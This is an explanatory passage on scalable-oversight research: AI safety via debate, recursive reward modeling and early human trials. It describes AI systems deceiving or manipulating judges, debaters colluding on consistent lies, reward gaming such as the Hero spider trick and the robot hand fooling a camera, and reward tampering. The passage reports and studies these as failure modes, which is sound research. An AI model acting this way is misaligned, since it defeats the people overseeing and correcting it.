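To estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They modeled the human judge as a computer program, H, that can do only a modest amount of computation.

"Modest" here means that a program runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. If it grows as the square, a question 100 symbols long takes 10,000 steps. If the number of steps doubled with every extra symbol, the same question would take about a million trillion trillion.

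P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer. A very large sudoku is an example, since anyone can check a completed grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

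Each statement the debaters add lets the same judge decide harder questions. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x such that", and ∀y means "for every y".

| Statements before the verdict | What the judge's program decides | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
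| Two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A game with two moves |
| As many as a polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

In the third row, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that Bob cannot refute with any reply y. Otherwise, Bob wins. The last row gives the paper's main theorem, which is that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

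### Counting primes in a debate

Counting primes is one of the paper's examples of a PSPACE problem. A program can quickly check whether a single number is prime, but each extra binary digit doubles how many numbers there are to check.

There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge makes her say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is false, and Bob says which.

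| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now checks only the number 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and awards the debate to Bob. The judge has done four small additions and one primality test. If Alice had said six and divided her count truthfully, any range Bob disputed would have led to a number she had described correctly.

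Doubling the range adds only one round, so 20 rounds are enough for numbers up to about a million. A short debate can therefore settle a question that would take the judge a very long time to work out in full.

The same halving works for any PSPACE problem. A memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program that uses only that memory and eventually stops must stop within 2ⁿ steps. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If she is lying about the end, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. After n rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate cannot solve problems beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out the result of any such debate by trying the possible lines of argument one at a time, which takes an enormous amount of time but little memory.

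The theorem applied older mathematics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the study of such arguments to Chandra and colleagues in 1981, with stronger results from Feige and Kilian in 1997.

### What the analogy leaves out

Irving and colleagues presented these results only as analogies. The results gave them reason to hope that the debaters' abilities and people's skill at training them, rather than the judge's ability to supervise, would limit what debate can do.

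The theorem assumes a judge who is slow but never makes a mistake. If a human judge makes an addition error in the third round, or believes that 15 is prime, the liar wins. Many real disputes may also not end in a fact that anyone can check, as the prime debate does.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A debate over how many primes there are among all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits would take about 1,000 rounds, which a patient judge could follow. But the best known way for Alice to find the true count takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could perform. Real debaters might not know the truth, or might know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error, which proved to be a serious difficulty in later trials with people. Later theory has addressed parts of this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires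 the honest debater to work in polynomial time, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript.

Randomness causes another problem. Suppose the debaters are simulating a random process, such as 1,000 coin tosses, and Alice claims that every toss came up heads. Heads is a plausible result for any toss Bob disputes, so the judge finds no error in it, even though 1,000 heads in a row is almost impossible. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the theorem hold, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical AI systems could learn to play that way, and they left the problem open.

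### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, because language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels. The debaters' extra information was a substitute for better reasoning ability.

The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from either six or four pixels, picked at random from the digit's bright pixels. The researchers then kept it fixed. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the right answers, which nobody would have in a real use of debate.

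One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They announced their digits and took turns revealing one pixel each. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading pixels. After the last pixel, the judge rated which of the two digits was more likely, and the debater who had announced that digit won.

In one game, the image showed a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which 5s and 6s share. The honest debater revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none, and won. Irving and colleagues explain that an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie.

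The debaters had no training. A program chose each of their moves by playing out 10,000 possible continuations and using the actual judge to determine the outcome of each. For every image, the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the liar as the winner if any lie succeeded.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
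|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four pixels from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. These gains depended heavily on a rule that made the liar commit to one digit in advance. Without this rule, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the gain from debate fell from 29.5 to 15 percentage points with six pixels and from 37 to 11.5 with four.

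The difference fits the reasoning behind the vacation example. A liar who has promised to defend an 8 needs pixels that look like an 8, whichever pixels the honest debater reveals. Without the promise, the liar can suggest an 8 in reply to one pixel and a 9 in reply to another, so the honest debater has to guard against all of these possible answers with two or three pixels.

The headline comparison somewhat favors debate, because the judge alone chooses among ten digits while the judge in the committed debate chooses between two. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the honest debater had to defeat all nine lies to get credit for an image. When the liar could change digits and each debater had two pixels, the honest debater won 68.4 percent of games moving second but only 51 percent moving first.

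Dishonest debaters succeeded mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. This rule prevented an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a line.

### From a classifier to a person

The experiment shows that an honest side can have the advantage when a judge sees little and every piece of evidence is genuine. However, a digit classifier is a poor guide to how people will judge. Unlike the classifier, people may have an opinion before the debate begins, sympathize with one side, or have a stake in the result. They may also misunderstand arguments, whereas the debaters show the classifier only pixels. Human judges would mostly hear claims, many of which they could not check.

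The experiment also did not test whether debaters learn to be honest. The researchers assigned one side the honest role, and both sides used search to play almost perfectly. They reasoned that if honesty beats every lie, a system trained to play optimally would become honest, but they did not train a system this way.

The researchers also tried a game with people in all three roles. Two players look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and tell a judge who cannot see it which animal it shows. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel, which is always genuine. An honest player might say that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the photograph shows a dog in a field and the green is a blade of grass. But grass would also be green at the top and bottom of the rectangle, so the liar has to account for the colours there too. Eventually the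 two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player can reveal.

In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won. The players generally limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, who had to invent a detailed false picture on the spot. An AI system might find this easier. Informal games among colleagues are also weak evidence. Irving and colleagues left formal experiments to future work and observed that someone could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

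### Will people judge well enough?

Much of the paper is about how debate could fail. One danger is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches one's existing beliefs. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, particularly if his argument relies on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

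Irving and colleagues answered that judges do not have to be perfect. The theory suggests that once judges are competent enough, the debaters' abilities become the main limit, and the question is whether people are that competent. If they aren't, developers could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to better ones, train judges, or change their instructions. They could also learn which topics people judge badly and not rely on debate there. The psychological evidence behind these suggestions was mixed. For example, some studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another did not.

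Irving later suggested that debate could reduce bias. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute, he cited an experiment in which employers who received pairs of identical résumés called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. A debater could tell the judge to ignore the name and look at the applicant's education. But debaters are trained to win, so they could also exploit the judge's bias. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that pointing out bias in this way helps only if bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

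People may also fail to understand the debate. In one example, the debaters argue over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that a particular lemma contains the first error, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they reach an inference so simple that the judge can check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. Alice cannot keep moving her objection to other lines, because she has already said where the first error is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, since nobody knew whether people could reliably check reasoning about words they don't understand.

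Good reasoning does not always follow a single line of argument, as a debate does. A doctor may reach a diagnosis from many weak signs. To defend such a diagnosis in a debate, Alice would have to summarize her evidence and let Bob attack any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that Bob can win only where Alice has overstated hers. But even an honest Alice will sometimes be overconfident by chance, and Bob can look for those points. This gives him an advantage against any answer that rests on many small pieces of evidence.

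When a question is too hard to settle, judges should reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can defend that position. For example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could then challenge her by trying to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If debaters didn't have to defend claims of ignorance, they could safely answer every question with "nobody can know." Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance acceptable but thought successful lies could be disastrous.

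### Will training find honest play?

No practical system will play perfectly, so it matters how nearly perfect debaters behave. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters would still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments. They admitted this hope was "far from a solid argument", and that much would depend on how judges weigh a better argument against a flaw the opponent exposes.

Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters learn to be honest, neither gets practice at exposing lies, so one could start lying again and win until the other relearns how to refute it. Developers can reduce this risk by making each debater also play against older versions, as the first AlphaGo program did. Its successors did well without this precaution, and self-play had also worked in chess and the video game Dota 2. But no theory explained why self-play should converge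 in general, and experience with board games may not apply to arguments before human judges.

### Training a system to persuade

The proposal rewards AI systems for convincing people, which seems to train them to deceive. Irving and colleagues replied that the rules don't require anyone to lie and that each debater's opponent has a strong incentive to expose deception. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but this would make the problem worse because the two could cooperate on a consistent set of lies that neither would gain by revealing. They also noted that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces systems that fool whoever supplies the reward, as the robot hand in front of the camera did.

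In an extreme case, a very capable Alice might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to achieve this. If statements are short, Alice would need several to manipulate the judge, and Bob could win by pointing out the attempt. This works only if Bob recognizes what Alice is doing and convinces the judge in time. Short statements also make it harder to defend an answer whose merits take a long time to explain, such as a well-designed computer program.

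Debate therefore relies mainly on the opponent to protect the judge from persuasive lies, and this works only where the honesty assumption holds. If a false story is more convincing than its refutation on some topics, training will teach the debaters to find those topics.

Using debate for safety also takes more computation than training a model only to answer, and some of the model's capacity may go into skill at arguing. Irving and colleagues hoped that looking for counterarguments would also improve the model's answers. They added that developers might not want to rely on answers that nobody can explain, even if systems without debate were stronger.

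### Two debaters or one questioner

To compare debate with amplification, Irving and colleagues divided amplification into three roles, each of which has a counterpart in debate. An Answerer answers questions, a Questioner breaks them into subquestions, and a Checker combines the replies into a final answer. In the October 2018 amplification paper, X is the Answerer, and H′, the model that imitates the person, fills the other two roles.

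| Role | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | Answerer, which learns to reproduce the combined answers | One debater, which learns to win |
| Chooses what to examine | Questioner, which learns to imitate a person's subquestions | The other debater, which learns to win |
| Reaches the final result | Checker, which learns to imitate how a person combines answers | The judge, or a reward model that predicts the judge's verdicts |

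In the parcel problem from the amplification experiment, amplification needs a correct result for every stretch of the parcel's journey. In a debate, Alice would state where the parcel was after each stretch, Bob would name the stretch she got wrong, and they would examine only that one.

The two methods also correspond to two definitions of PSPACE, as the class of problems that a game of polynomial length can decide and as the class that a program can solve by breaking problems into parts to a polynomial depth. In theory, they should therefore have similar capabilities. Christiano and Irving both came to believe that the methods would probably either both work or both fail.

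Debate and amplification are only approximately equivalent. Debaters learn from the result of a whole debate, usually by reinforcement learning, while the simplest form of amplification learns from every step by copying answers. Debate can also use fewer levels. Suppose a person has to choose among 64 vacation destinations but can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs a knockout tournament with six levels of comparisons, but debate needs only two statements, because Alice names the best destination and Bob has to find a better one.

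Researchers could make amplification more like debate by training its Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, which would remove debate's advantage in the vacation example. They could also make debate more like amplification by starting debaters off with statements written by people.

### What debate changed

Debate kept the decomposition assumption but has an adversary supply the subquestions by attacking the weakest part of the answer, whereas in amplification a person has to think of them, or at least show a model how to. This difference matters most when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the one that would reveal a mistake.

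Debate added the honesty assumption and brought back the evaluation assumption, now as the claim that judging a debate is easier than taking part in it. It dropped the preservation assumption, since no trusted helper has to pass its alignment on to a successor, but it needs self-play to settle on honest behaviour instead. It kept the judge, competitiveness and training assumptions, but did not try to ensure that the training assumption held. Irving and colleagues left it to other methods to make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations or on inputs designed to make it fail, and warned that the training process could be unsafe even if the final debaters were honest.

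## Recursive reward modeling, November 2018

Amplification and debate train systems to answer questions, while recursive reward modeling trains agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as visiting websites and then writing an email. Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg proposed the method at DeepMind in November 2018, a month after the amplification paper. People train an agent with a reward model, as in the backflip experiment, and then use that agent to help them judge a more capable one.

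Leike and colleagues presented this as a research direction and did not test the recursive part. They warned readers not to treat it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

### Learning what the user wants

Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained the difficulty with two games. In one game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that no human would have made, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. In a boat-racing game, an agent found a lagoon where point-scoring buoys kept reappearing, and it circled there instead of finishing the race. Training an agent to imitate people would rule out both behaviours, but only the Go move served the goal of its game, so Leike wanted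 a way to tell agents what the goal is.

The proposal therefore separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the goal from the user's feedback, and reinforcement learning finds the behaviour. The user only needs to know whether the outcome was good, not which of a hundred moves won the game. Teaching by demonstration, in contrast, requires someone who already knows nearly the best behaviour, so the agent usually can't become much better than its teacher.

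Leike and colleagues hoped that a good enough reward model would prevent a whole class of problems, including agents that interfere with their off switch, cause irreversible side effects or cheat when unsupervised. They argued that a suitable reward exists whenever an agent can complete the task without these problems, because rewarding only problem-free behaviour makes that behaviour optimal. But they acknowledged that this doesn't show a reward model could learn such a reward from a realistic amount of feedback.

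### The two stated assumptions

The proposal depends on two stated assumptions. The first is that a reward model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and neural networks had already learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. This assumption is close to the training assumption, but it concerns the reward model instead of the agent.

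The other, the evaluation assumption, is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" can mean that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If this is true, users can train agents to do things the users themselves could not do, and a helper can be simpler than the agent it helps to judge, as the recursion requires.

Leike and colleagues' exception for yes-or-no questions applies to any task with few possible outcomes. Suppose an agent has read a 200-page contract and the user asks whether the supplier can raise the price. If the agent answers only "yes", the user has to do the whole task again to check the answer. If the agent also explains its answer by citing clause 41, the user only has to read that clause, and the assumption holds again. This works less well if the answer is "no", because the agent has no single clause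 to cite and the user has to check that nothing in the contract allows a price increase.

Machine-learning researcher Jason Wei makes a similar claim about more recent reinforcement learning in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. For example, he writes that engineers need many years to code a website like Instagram, but checking whether the site works is quick. That is true of the features a visitor can see, but the visitor could easily miss a security hole.

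### How the recursion works

Leike and colleagues gave several reasons why people cannot judge every outcome unaided. An outcome may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network. It may involve too many numbers to look at, like the internal activity of a neural network. Its effects may also take a long time to appear, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

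The recursion begins with an agent, A₁, whose task is simple enough for the user to judge alone. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. At level k, training works like this:

1. Agent Aₖ attempts its task.
2. Agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate the result, for example by summarizing it, finding relevant facts or solving a smaller problem that the user has split off.
3. The user gives feedback, and a reward model learns to predict it.
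4. Reinforcement learning trains Aₖ to increase the predicted reward.

Aₖ does the work, and Aₖ₋₁ helps the user assess it. The helper's task has to be narrower and simpler, or the user would need an equally capable system before training a new one. Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense in practice to train all the agents together. They could even be copies of one agent in different roles.

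In the paper's main example, a user wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Giving feedback is slow because the user would have to read every draft in full. Helpers could instead summarize the plot, describe how the characters develop, check spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. The user would then judge the novel from these reports. Each report covers one aspect of the book and is much shorter than a novel. Most educated people could write such a report, though few could write a good novel.

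The user also trains the helpers with reward modeling, so the user has to judge a plot summary without having read the novel. According to Leike's 2019 account, users who can't judge a helper's work directly should break that evaluation down as well. Another helper could summarize single chapters, which the user can read and check.

Leike used the design of a computer chip to show how a user would set up the hierarchy. A finished design may be too complicated for even an expert to understand, but the user can name the properties that matter, such as speed and heat. A helper evaluates each property, for example by writing a report on how hot the chip will get. The user keeps breaking down evaluations until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training starts with these simplest tasks and works upwards. At the top, one reward model learns to predict the combined verdict of the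 people and helpers, because consulting them about everything the main agent does would take too long.

Leike and colleagues compared recursive reward modeling to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. If everyone is very competent, such a company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even evaluate.

### Missing a part of the evaluation

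The user has to make sure that the parts of an evaluation cover everything that matters. If the evaluation leaves out one aspect, the new agent may change that aspect in any way that increases its reward. For example, if none of the novelist's helpers checks for plagiarism, the agent could earn a high reward by copying a published book.

*Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019) lists checks for an agent that writes research papers. Helpers report whether the paper is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. Peer reviewers do the same, but the list omits whether the experiments were ethical, so an agent trained on these four checks would have no incentive to keep its experiments ethical.

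Leike and colleagues also suggested using recursive reward modeling to work out how to split up an evaluation. One agent would propose a split, and a simpler agent would point out what the proposal leaves out. In 2019 Leike expected human experts to do the splitting at first. He guessed that many tasks would need only three or five levels, and called agents that propose their own splits "very, very far future stuff".

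### A plan and its largest weakness

The simplest case of assisted evaluation has two agents. A₂ proposes a plan, and A₁ names what it considers the plan's largest weakness. The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan.

For example, suppose a teacher wants a plan for a school trip. There are three possible plans, and A₁ can raise three possible objections. The table gives the teacher's verdict on each plan after hearing each objection.

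| Plan | "It costs too much" | "It takes too long" | "It isn't safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum by bus | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The lake by bicycle | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The capital by plane | Fail | Pass | Pass |

If A₂ proposes cycling to the lake, A₁ will mention safety, since this is the only objection that would make the teacher reject the plan. A teacher thinking only about cost might otherwise have approved it. A₂ can be sure of success only by proposing the museum, which the teacher will approve whatever A₁ says.

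Call the plan x and the objection y, and let φ(x, y) mean that plan x passes after objection y. A₂ succeeds if it finds a plan that passes every objection:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") are called quantifiers. When an unaided user judges an agent, the formula is only ∃x φ(x), meaning that there is an outcome the user approves. Each new level adds a quantifier, alternating between the two. If the teacher can't tell whether an objection is sound, another agent could offer the best reply, z. A plan is then good if every objection to it has a successful reply, and the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z).

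Leike and colleagues took this analogy with complexity classes from the debate paper. They added that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggested the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. Christiano called the analogy loose because real agents do not find the best answer at each step. If A₁ overlooks the danger of the lake road, for example, the plan passes and the formula no longer describes what happened.

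### Do errors build up?

Leike and colleagues compared their argument for safety to proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true of every positive whole number by proving it for 1 and then proving that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. In recursive reward modeling, the user can judge A₁ directly, so A₁ should be aligned. If A₁ is aligned, its help will be honest and useful, so the user will judge A₂ well, and A₂ should be aligned too. The same reasoning applies to A₃ and every later agent.

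Unlike a mathematical statement, which is either true or false, an agent can be slightly misaligned. The argument therefore holds only if reward modeling with good feedback produces aligned agents and there is a limit on how far errors accumulate. Leike and colleagues considered it an important open question whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in training the next.

A simple calculation, which does not come from their paper, illustrates what is at stake. Suppose that 1 percent of the user's verdicts at each level are wrong even if the helpers make no mistakes. Suppose also that helpers make mistakes as often as the verdicts that trained them. If eₖ is the share of wrong verdicts at level k, then

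e₁ = 1% and eₖ = 1% + c × eₖ₋₁

Here c is the rate of wrong verdicts divided by each helper's rate of mistakes. If the user catches half of the helpers' mistakes, c is 0.5. If every mistake leads to one wrong verdict, c is 1. If each verdict depends on two helpers, and a mistake by either makes it wrong, c is about 2.

| Effect of helpers' mistakes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
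| c = 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 1.9% |
| c = 1 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| c = 2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 31% |

If c is 0.5, the share of wrong verdicts stays below 2 percent no matter how many levels there are. If c is 2, almost a third of verdicts are wrong by the fifth level, which is within the depth Leike had in mind. Breaking an evaluation into more parts makes each part easier, but it can also raise c because it adds helpers who might be wrong.

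The calculation assumes that mistakes happen by chance. But reinforcement learning steers an agent towards whatever the user wrongly approves, so even a rare mistake can shape most of what the agent does.

Leike and colleagues hoped to reduce errors, and so lower c, by using groups of agents or training agents to look for mistakes. Errors had not grown out of control in the amplification experiment, which gave some reason for optimism, but that experiment used problems with exact answers. Leike said in 2019 that his team had not yet done much work on the question. Even *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which calculates the best number of steps for some simple oversight games, describes most guarantees for such chains as qualitative.

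### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues named five challenges for reward modeling. All of them arise even without recursion.

Collecting enough feedback may be too expensive. Existing films and books contain a lot of information about what people want, but somebody would have to label it. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million.

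The distribution of feedback is a problem because an agent needs accurate predictions about states it has never visited, both to find good outcomes and to avoid bad ones.

An agent can't learn by trial and error to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot serving poison. Users could describe such outcomes in advance, or a second model could block dangerous actions. Blocking may work better than a large penalty, because an agent might accept the penalty to get an even larger reward later.

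The two remaining challenges, reward hacking and the reward-result gap, threaten the induction argument most directly.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting more reward than the user intended by exploiting a loophole. Leike and colleagues divided it into reward gaming, in which the reward model wrongly gives high reward to some behavior, and reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward.

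In the Atari game Hero, players earn points by shooting spiders with a laser. Leike described an agent that stood close to a spider, started to shoot and then turned around, so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward anyway. The spider survived, so the agent could do this again and again.

In an Atari experiment, Borja Ibarz and others had taken a fully trained reward model, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's actual score collapsed.

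The usual remedy is to keep collecting feedback during training. A person watching Hero can see that the spider is still alive and correct the reward model. This works only if the person recognizes the loophole, and recursive reward modeling is for tasks in which the user might not. The helpers then have to find it, but their own reward models may have loopholes too. Leike and colleagues thought that improving the reward model could fix reward gaming in principle. They wrote that whether this would work in practice was "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

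An agent can tamper with its reward without fooling the reward model, so a more accurate model would not prevent tampering. In Super Mario World, for example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues suggested making software more secure and building agents that use their current reward model to evaluate plans before acting. Such an agent has no reason to change its reward model, because the change would earn no reward under the current one.

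### The reward-result gap

An agent can also behave badly when its reward is correct. To describe this, Leike and colleagues imagined working backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward it seems to be maximizing. The reward-result gap is the difference between this reward and the one the reward model gives.

The gap can have ordinary causes. An agent that explores too little may never discover the behaviour that would earn the most reward. If rewards are too rare, it may learn almost nothing, and it may stop improving too early in training. It may also meet new conditions after training, or inputs that an attacker designed to confuse it. Developers who know about such a weakness can adjust the reward to compensate, for example by discouraging the agent from going near unsafe situations.

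The proposal depends on the training assumption here, because even perfect human judgement at every level would not close the gap between what is rewarded and what a system learns to do. A helper with such a gap could give bad advice even though the user had rewarded only good advice. In 2019 Leike also called it an open question whether training might produce a system that pursues its own objective, a worry that became more prominent that year.

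### Finding a task to test it on

Thirteen months after the paper, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage". A good test needs a task that people can't evaluate directly but that AI systems can already learn, and there were few such tasks in 2019.

Leike considered chess as a substitute. Suppose no program could recognize checkmate and the user was a beginner who found it hard to see. A helper could colour the squares under attack, making checkmate much easier to recognize. The experiment could show how well an agent learns from slightly inaccurate feedback, but Leike thought there were easier ways to study this. Since programs already played chess very well, success would not have impressed anyone.

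Leike also doubted that the method would suit moral philosophy, because the lowest level of the hierarchy needs questions that a person can answer by observation. A user could judge whether a philosophy book was original and interesting, but Leike did not know how they would judge whether it had changed their values for the better.

Evidence is still limited, and the 2026 survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank recursive reward modeling against debate, or against rewarding each step of a system's reasoning, for agents in commercial use.

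### Is it a form of amplification?

Vika (2018) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. In the comments, Wei Dai, a regular contributor, asked whether the paper's agenda was a subset of Christiano's, since Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. If so, Dai was glad more people would work on Christiano's agenda, but disappointed that DeepMind was unlikely to offer an independent approach.

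Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". His team had understood amplification to mean training a model to reproduce an expert's reasoning, which they considered quite different. The paper illustrates that approach by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats a year and how long shops store them, and the model would learn to ask the same questions. Recursive reward modeling doesn't require the agent to reason this way. The user only has to judge its estimate, with help if necessary.

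By then Leike also understood amplification more broadly, as a framework that included recursive reward modeling, debate and even AlphaGo, and he wondered what it excluded.

Christiano answered that iterated amplification was indeed a very general framework, covering methods that alternate between amplification and distillation. Recursive reward modeling fits this description, though he understood that the DeepMind team had arrived at it mostly independently. He hoped research on either method would help with the other.

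He did not think that debate fitted the framework, at least on its face. But he and Irving believed that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail. This made them somewhat more optimistic that they were studying the right questions, because the answers would matter to both methods.

The same belief supports Dai's disappointment, because working on several methods protects less against failure than it seems to when the methods share weaknesses. For example, all three would suffer if people turned out to be unable to break down hard evaluations.

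Another reader asked how the method would add 1, 2, 3 and 4, and whether one agent would split the problem into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4. Leike said that this described imitating expert reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, the agent can find the sum in any way, and only the evaluation of its answer is broken down.

### Is the user safe?

Dai also wrote that people behave safely in the narrow range of situations they are used to, but that a very intelligent AI system might change a user's surroundings so much that the user's judgement stopped being reliable. If the system did this in pursuit of reward, the user might give it approving feedback.

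Leike agreed that this was an important problem. People who give feedback have to be aligned themselves, or at least notice when their judgement is unreliable and ask for help. He said DeepMind was thinking about it, but it was outside the scope of the paper. His team chose to study one agent and one user because they considered this the hardest technical part of alignment. For the same reason, they left open whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences and when an agent should disobey.

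Dai did not think the problem could be set aside so easily. He imagined a user that was an AI system, with preferences that made sense only in familiar situations and were partly random elsewhere. A second agent might satisfy those preferences perfectly by leading the user into situations where the preferences no longer made sense. The agent would be aligned by a simple definition, but many people would reject that conclusion. Dai accepted that assuming a safe user could be a useful first step, as long as researchers made clear what would remain unsolved.

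His objection is also a problem for the induction argument. The user gives feedback at every level of the hierarchy, and the user's part becomes more abstract as the helpers take over more of the work. A flaw in the user's judgement could therefore affect every agent at once, and adding helpers would not necessarily reveal it.

### What recursive reward modeling changed

Recursive reward modeling made explicit the assumption that evaluating behavior is easier than producing it. It assumed that the evaluation of a task, rather than the task itself, can be broken into easier parts. People no longer have to show a model how to reason, so the method may take less effort than imitating experts, but Leike and colleagues expected it to give users less insight into how the agent works. The proposal also extended AI-assisted oversight from systems that answer questions to agents that act.

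Recursive reward modeling brought back the preservation assumption, which debate had dropped. Whether errors accumulate, which would undermine that assumption, was explicitly left open. The proposal does not generally need the honesty assumption, although the version that pairs a plan with its largest weakness comes close to a debate. It kept the competitiveness assumption as a requirement and the training assumption as a problem to solve, and added the assumption that a reward model can learn what a user intends. It kept the judge assumption only for a single user who is assumed to be safe.

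## Trials with people and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2019 to 2021

By the end of 2018, there were three proposals for AI-assisted oversight but very little evidence about how people would perform in them. The debate experiment had used a neural network as the judge, and the amplification experiment had used a short program in place of the person. The research organization Ought and a team at OpenAI then ran trials in which people took every role, including those meant for AI systems.

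### People in place of machines

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell argued for testing debate with people. Whether debate works depends on how well people judge arguments, which is a question for psychology. Language models could not yet hold a real debate, but researchers could start without them by having two people argue in front of a third. This resembles the Wizard of Oz technique, in which designers of computer systems have a hidden person play the part of a machine that doesn't exist yet. In Irving and Askell's version, everyone would know that the debaters were human.

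Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it, whether good reasoning or bias. Debate might therefore work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They did not know which side of the threshold most people were on, and they called the threshold only an intuition. They hoped that researchers could find or train unusually good judges, as psychologists had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

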